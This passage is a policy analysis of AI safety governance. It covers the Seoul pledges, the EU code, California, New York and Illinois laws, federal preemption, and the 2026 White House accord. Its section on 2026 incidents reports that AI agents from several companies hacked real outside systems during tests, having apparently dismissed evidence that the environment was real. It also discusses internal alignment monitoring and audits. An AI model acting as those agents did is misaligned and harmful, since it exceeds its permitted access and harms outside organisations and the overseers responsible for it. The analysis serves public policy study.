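For a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue, the EU's maximum fine would be $600 million, whereas a $1 million fine would equal less than half an hour of revenue.

The next table compares the Seoul promises with these rules. The EU column describes the code, since it is more specific than the act.

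| Seoul promise | EU code | US state laws | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Send it to the EU's AI Office, and publish a summary if needed to manage risks | Publish it and comply with it | Strengthened, but less public in the EU |
| Set thresholds for intolerable risk | Define measurable risk tiers, including one the model has not reached | Describe the thresholds, which the company still chooses | Strengthened in the EU, kept in the states |
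| Stop if risks stay above the thresholds | Proceed only if the risks are acceptable under the company's framework | No general duty to stop | Kept in the EU, dropped in the states |
| Explain changes to the approach | Record the changes and reasons for the AI Office | In California, publish a changed framework and the reasons within 30 days | Strengthened |
| Involve outsiders in assessing risk | Use independent evaluators, with exceptions | Describe any use of outsiders; in Illinois, undergo annual audits from 2028 | Strengthened in the EU and Illinois |
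| No promise to report incidents | Report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | Report within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Added |

Some of these promises are becoming legal obligations. California's law, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Since January 2026, a large developer that ignores its own framework has risked a fine, whereas in 2024 it would only have broken a promise. The law also requires the framework to cover subjects from the Seoul text, such as thresholds, safeguards and the security of model weights.

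Lawmakers probably drew more on the companies' existing practice than on the Seoul summit. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published frameworks before the summit, and lawmakers could have copied those directly. The summit extended the practice to companies that had not yet adopted it, which made it easier to argue that the rest of the industry could comply.

California's SB 53 may also discourage companies from promising much. Companies can now be fined for breaking their own frameworks, so a careful lawyer would advise them to write "may consider" instead of "will". Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic has a compliance framework for the Californian and EU laws that is separate from its voluntary policy, so promises that appear only in the voluntary policy do not automatically become legal duties under SB 53.

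*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Auditors could check whether a company follows its framework, which outsiders have mostly been unable to do. As with Responsible Care's certification, though, an audit of procedures would not necessarily show that a model is safe.

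### The stricter bills that failed

The state laws are weaker evidence for the stepping-stone reading than they appear, because the bills that came before them were stricter. California's legislature was already considering SB 1047 when companies signed the Seoul pledge. That bill would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm and required annual outside audits. OpenAI opposed it. Anthropic criticised early drafts, and its chief executive later gave cautious support. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and signed the much milder SB 53 a year later.

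Something similar happened in New York. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 also prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the act only with amendments that removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine to $3 million.

In both states, lawmakers dropped the duty not to release a dangerous model and kept the duty to publish a framework. This fits the idea that a pledge can weaken support for a stricter law while strengthening support for a law that copies the pledge. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the Illinois bill. Companies that already publish frameworks gain from rules that make their competitors do the same.

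The stricter bills may have failed for reasons other than the pledges. Newsom objected to SB 1047 mainly because it applied to models according to their size and cost, regardless of how risky their use was. Companies and investors also lobbied hard against the bill, and might have defeated it even without voluntary commitments to point to.

In a 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI warned of "duplication and inconsistencies" between state requirements and the safety frameworks that the US government and its allies were already advancing. It proposed that California treat a company as compliant if it had signed the EU's code or a safety agreement with a federal agency, which would have let a voluntary agreement take the place of the state's own rules. OpenAI took no public position on SB 53 itself.

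Other opponents have relied less on the pledges. The Future of Life Institute reports that TechNet, an industry group that represents Google, opposed SB 53 as too broad and warned that it could expose trade secrets. Another trade association that Google belongs to opposed the Illinois bill. Leading the Future, a political group that OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman helped found, has raised more than $125 million to fight rules it considers burdensome, including mandatory safety testing before release. OpenAI says it does not fund such groups directly. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation.

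Companies pledged in Seoul to assess their models before release, but some of the industry's most prominent figures are funding Leading the Future to stop legislators from requiring such assessments. They may believe that officials would write bad tests, or they may want to remain free to skip testing.

### Federal override

The federal government could undo state laws that have made voluntary AI pledges binding. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states whose laws the administration considered onerous.

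An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Zhang and colleagues conclude that overriding these laws generally requires an act of Congress. As of early December 2026, they still stood. California's had been in force for eleven months, and New York had opened registration for the companies its act will cover from January, according to *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), an article in The Paypers.

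OpenAI supported a federal override of state AI laws in 2025, arguing that a single national framework would be better for innovation. Anthropic opposed an override that year because it could weaken oversight, although the company also preferred federal rules to a patchwork of state ones. A federal law with the same duties as the state laws would extend those duties nationwide, but an override without replacement rules would leave American developers with only their voluntary promises, any EU duties and general laws such as those on fraud.

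### Domestic laws without a treaty

None of these laws is a treaty. California can repeal SB 53 without consulting anyone, and no foreign government can demand that it enforce the law. The AI Act binds all 27 EU members, so it resembles the EU directive on port inspections, but it creates no obligations for the United States or China.

Domestic laws can apply to foreign companies that do business in the jurisdiction. A Chinese developer that offers a sufficiently capable model in the EU must comply with the AI Act, even though Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai have taken no public position on the code. But a company that stays out of those markets can ignore their rules. The laws only partly answer the companies' complaint about competitors, because an American developer can still say that a pause would let a Chinese one move ahead.

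Zhang and colleagues still see some convergence between countries. A non-binding Chinese framework on AI safety covers many of the dangers in the EU code and SB 53, including weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. Zhang and colleagues recommend that China also require its frontier developers to maintain safety frameworks. Negotiators would then have comparable rules on thresholds and incident reports to work from, much as the drafters of the Chernobyl conventions had the IAEA's guidelines. But the negotiators would have only the EU's version of a duty to stop.

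## The 2026 AI agent incidents and the White House accord

In the summer of 2026, several companies' AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks with little supervision) broke into outside organisations' systems during tests. On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The same day, a senator blocked a bill that would have made some safety measures compulsory. This sequence resembles the older crises more closely than the AI summits do, because the accord followed actual incidents.

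### From 90 days to 30

Washington's first response to dangerous new models came before companies disclosed the incidents. In April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners a model called Mythos Preview, which could find thousands of unknown software flaws. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary testing framework:

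1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models".
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, partly to help protect critical infrastructure.

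The framework covers only hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

An earlier draft of the order had a 90-day review window. The White House postponed a signing ceremony on 21 May because of concerns that the order could hurt American competitiveness, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) attributes the delay to objections from the industry and from the investor David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI. Companies are free to skip the review, but critics of its length may have expected that refusing would be difficult in practice.

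Others raised the same objection after Trump signed. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, calls the order "voluntary in form" but notes that it sets up substantial government machinery for reviewing models. A consultant quoted by PPC Land predicted that voluntary review would become expected, then standard and finally mandatory. Another analyst thought the leading companies would take part, if only to forestall stricter rules, the motive that the preemption models assume.

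The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence for AI models. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026), an article in Lawfare, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

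If so, a voluntary measure became partly compulsory within weeks, without any new law. This differs from soft law hardening into binding law, because companies have no published rule to follow and outsiders cannot check whether officials treat them equally. The Information reported that in early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

### What the agents did

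Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had dismissed evidence that their environment was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

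Meta and Google confirmed similar intrusions by their models, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026). OpenAI's models had also hacked outside systems. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months earlier.

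The incidents did far less damage than Bhopal or Chernobyl, but they gave legislators a much clearer idea of what to regulate than the general warnings before the Bletchley summit had. For example, a law could require companies to isolate their tests or to report any intrusion within a set time.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress had several binding proposals to choose from:

- In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a bill for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models, with a voluntary system for reporting incidents (Axios' *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan* (2026)).
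- Senate negotiators discussed a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026)). Their draft would also have let the government block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.
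- Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, as Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reports.
- Republican John Kennedy wanted to require a "kill switch" that companies would control.
- A House Democrat drafted a bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

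In late September Warner introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Unlike the earlier one, it would make incident reporting compulsory, within 30 days in most cases and within 72 hours if there was an imminent threat to national security. The two bills differ in other ways, but the summer's disclosures are a plausible reason for this change.

### The accord of 29 September

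The accord is one page long. Trump signed it with the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Google (Sundar Pichai), Meta (Mark Zuckerberg) and the chip maker Nvidia (Jensen Huang). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his company, and Elon Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the White House lunch that day, but neither Amazon nor Microsoft signed. webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the text, in which each company agrees to four layers of oversight:

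1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from entering technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
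4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards.

The first layer responds directly to the summer's incidents. The other three mostly concern whether the controls are "operating as intended", and each company decides what its controls are intended to do. If a company plans for staff to review 1% of its agents' sessions and they do, an auditor could honestly report that the control is operating as intended, even if 1% is far too little to catch an intrusion. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord does not include a threshold at which a company must stop work.

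The accord also has no penalties and does not require companies to publish the auditors' findings. Trump called it "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) note in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the companies were already doing some of what they pledged, or had already promised to, as in their 2023 White House commitments. The accord is therefore shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, at least for the careful companies.

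One sentence allows for a future law: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." The wording is weaker than that of the 2023 commitments because the signatories do not treat regulation as the expected next step.

| | June executive order | September accord | Warner's September bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force on companies | None | None | Binding |
| Government access before release | Up to 30 days, if the company agrees | None promised | At least 45 days |
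| Who sets the standards | The NSA, for deciding which models qualify | Each company, with regular joint meetings | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| Incident reports to the government | Not covered | Not covered | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if urgent |
| External auditor | Not covered | Yes, hired by the company | Not in the reported terms |

The accord and Warner's bill overlap less than the headlines suggested. A company could keep every promise in the accord without giving the government access to its models or telling it about an intrusion. The accord is therefore a poor substitute for the bill in substance, though it could still be an effective one politically.

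### Whether the accord stopped the Warner bill

Warner asked the Senate on 29 September to pass his bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate's commerce committee, objected. The White House released the accord later that day.

The bill's prospects were already poor:

- On 11 September, Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported that senators disagreed about how far a law should go.
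- On 15 September, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) described a Congress without a consensus and a president who still opposed regulation.
- On 16 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, wrote that the chance of a law before the November elections had essentially gone.
- Early on 29 September, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the main talks, between Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were at a standstill.

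According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), Cruz said the bill would give too much authority to the safety board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and warned against legislating hastily. His stated reasons did not include the accord. He said he was still working on his own bill.

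Because a single objection blocks the request, its failure is weak evidence about opinion in the Senate. If each of the 100 senators had only a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others, the request would still fail 63% of the time. Warner probably did not expect it to succeed, but a failed request can still put an opponent on record.

The accord is therefore unlikely to have caused the objection. Cruz could have known that an accord was coming, but he had enough other reasons to object. More likely, both events resulted from opposition to regulation among Republican leaders and in the White House. Trump said that morning that he would "never stifle" the technology. He also called on Congress to write his preferred term for AI, "super intelligence", into law, so he was willing to ask for legislation when he wanted it. The main obstacle to a binding rule seems to have been that the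 president did not want one, rather than a procedural requirement like the ratification of treaties.

House Speaker Mike Johnson's remarks are better evidence that the accord relieved pressure on Congress. After the lunch, he praised the industry's "statement of principles" and committed to no legislation, promising only that lawmakers would continue to assess and deliberate. He might, however, have been just as noncommittal without the accord.

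The accord did not satisfy the bill's supporters. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reports that Warner promised on 1 October to keep pushing the bill, although he expected Congress to be away until after the elections of 3 November. Brian Schatz, a Democratic co-sponsor, wanted the Senate to take up the issue between the elections and January. Hawley called for mandatory testing in a newspaper article on the day of the accord. By early December Congress had not passed such a law.

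### Deadlines in December

Trump said in September that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". The resulting task force, called the Super Intelligence Force, met the six companies on 3 December, 65 days after the signing. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The White House then published the accord's first dates, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, sets out:

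| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal safety team |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a roadmap and timeline for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a board committee meeting to review compliance |

The dates make the accord more precise, and anyone can check whether a company has announced a roadmap. They also partly address the criticism that a vague pledge will stay vague. The Seoul commitments had one deadline, and the North Sea ministers set an eight-year deadline in 1987.

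The last item is worded more weakly than the rest. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, which carries a Reuters report, the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by then, so a company whose committee meets in March could say it had aimed for January.

The order of the deadlines is another problem. Companies should hire their auditors a month before they need to have minimum standards, so auditors may have little to audit against at first. The board committees could also meet on the day the standards take effect, before anyone knows whether the standards work.

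Stan points out that no date has been set for the auditors to finish. The published commitments also leave other questions open:

- what qualifies a firm to audit a frontier model, and how independent it must be of the company that pays it
- whether the government or the public will see the results
- how strict the minimum standards must be, and whether they will be the same at all six companies
- what happens to a company that misses a deadline or fails an audit

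The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme took about fifteen years to require outside certification, so the AI companies have promised an outside check unusually early. But that check adds little if the auditor never has to finish or publish a report. The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could eventually settle some of these questions for companies that operate there.

### Washington, Beijing and international law

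The six signatories are all American, and the accord creates no commitments between governments. During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington the week before the signing, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. An intrusion by an AI agent could look like a deliberate attack by the country where the agent was developed, so a quick explanation could prevent retaliation. But the agreement, as Rugaber and colleagues describe it, does not oblige either side to report anything. After Chernobyl, states accepted a legal duty to notify each other of nuclear accidents, though only those that could have effects across borders.

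Trump was also lukewarm about going further. He told reporters on 29 September that he had not wanted to do anything with China "because we're leading".

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that the Chinese account was that AI should remain "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America (November 2026), no written statement from the talks contained that agreement. The agreement is therefore not a treaty under the Vienna Convention's definition, and even as a pledge it has no agreed wording that anyone could hold the governments to.

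The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), written by a group of international lawyers, argues that under existing law a state that knows of a seriously harmful cyber operation from its territory must take feasible steps to stop it. On this view, if an American company's AI agent disrupted a hospital in another country, the United States would have to act once it knew. But the manual rejects a general duty to prevent such operations, so the rule would not require a government to inspect AI laboratories in advance.

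Even this limited duty is in dispute. A UN group of government experts included a similar principle in a 2015 report, but as a voluntary norm that states "should" follow. Britain said in 2021 that state practice had not yet established a specific binding rule for cyberspace. A new treaty could settle the matter, though no government has publicly proposed one. It could also add a duty to report incidents, for which the Chernobyl notification convention would be an obvious model.

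The European Union can use an existing law, the AI Act. The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the intrusions as soon as December, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Reuters on 4 December. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Act does not apply to the incidents that led to the accord, even though it is binding.

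### Defenders, critics and signatories who want a law

When reporters asked Trump why the companies should regulate themselves, he answered, "Because they're outstanding people." David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord balances regulation with the freedom needed for innovation, including innovation in safety. Methods for controlling agents are changing quickly, and a statute could require methods that soon become obsolete. This is the usual argument for a pledge while the facts are uncertain. The argument is weaker for incident reporting, because a government can require a company to report an intrusion without knowing how to prevent the next one.

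Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research institute on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the danger. Schatz asked the Senate whether companies preparing for record-breaking stock market flotations would put safety ahead of their share price.

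Investors could also punish a company for a serious accident, which complicates Schatz's argument. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" while setting out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, Basu reports. Existing law could also give the accord a little force once companies sell shares to the public. A company that falsely told investors it had an independent safety auditor could face a lawsuit. But the lawsuit would be over the false statement rather than the missing auditor, so a careful company could avoid it by saying less.

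Amodei's position is the most complicated. He called for a slowdown in September, with support from OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Musk. He then signed the accord but told reporters that it was only "a start". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law with several requirements that the accord lacks:

- mandatory risk assessments and outside testing
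- evaluators working inside the companies
- government power to block risky training
- a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one

He opposes a general pause. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning a leading company would use regulation to hold back its competitors (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

Anthropic might gain from rules that smaller rivals would find expensive. But the plan would also restrict Anthropic, which has some of the most capable models and would have to wait like everyone else. Amodei's signature makes it easier for opponents of a law to argue that even the industry's most worried executive has accepted self-regulation. Refusing to sign would have denied them that argument, though it probably wouldn't have changed any votes in September. Calling for legislation while signing a pledge is consistent if the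 company also opposes using the pledge as a reason for delay.

### The three questions

Binding proposals were under consideration when the companies signed, which makes the accord a better test of preemption than the AI summits. But these proposals were all domestic bills. No government had proposed a treaty on AI agents, so the accord did not displace one.

The proposals were already faring badly before the accord and continued to do so afterwards. The accord's effect should be easier to see in 2027, when a new Congress meets. If senators who were willing to support a bill in September start citing the accord as a reason to wait, that would be evidence of preemption. Opponents citing it would be weaker evidence, since they would probably have voted against the bill anyway. The accord may also reduce public support for regulation less than an industry-wide programme would, because experiments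 have found that voluntary programmes reduce that support most when every company joins.

It is too early to say whether the accord's terms will become binding law. Congress could write the four layers into law fairly easily, because the largest developers have already accepted them. But a law that copied the accord would leave out early government access and incident reporting, the parts of Warner's bill that the companies have not accepted. The laws in California and New York similarly left out the stricter duties in earlier bills.

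Compliance is also unknown because the first deadline is 31 December. The promise to hire an auditor by then would be easy to keep, but complying will be harder when an auditor finds a serious fault in a model that a company is about to release. Outsiders may never learn of the finding.
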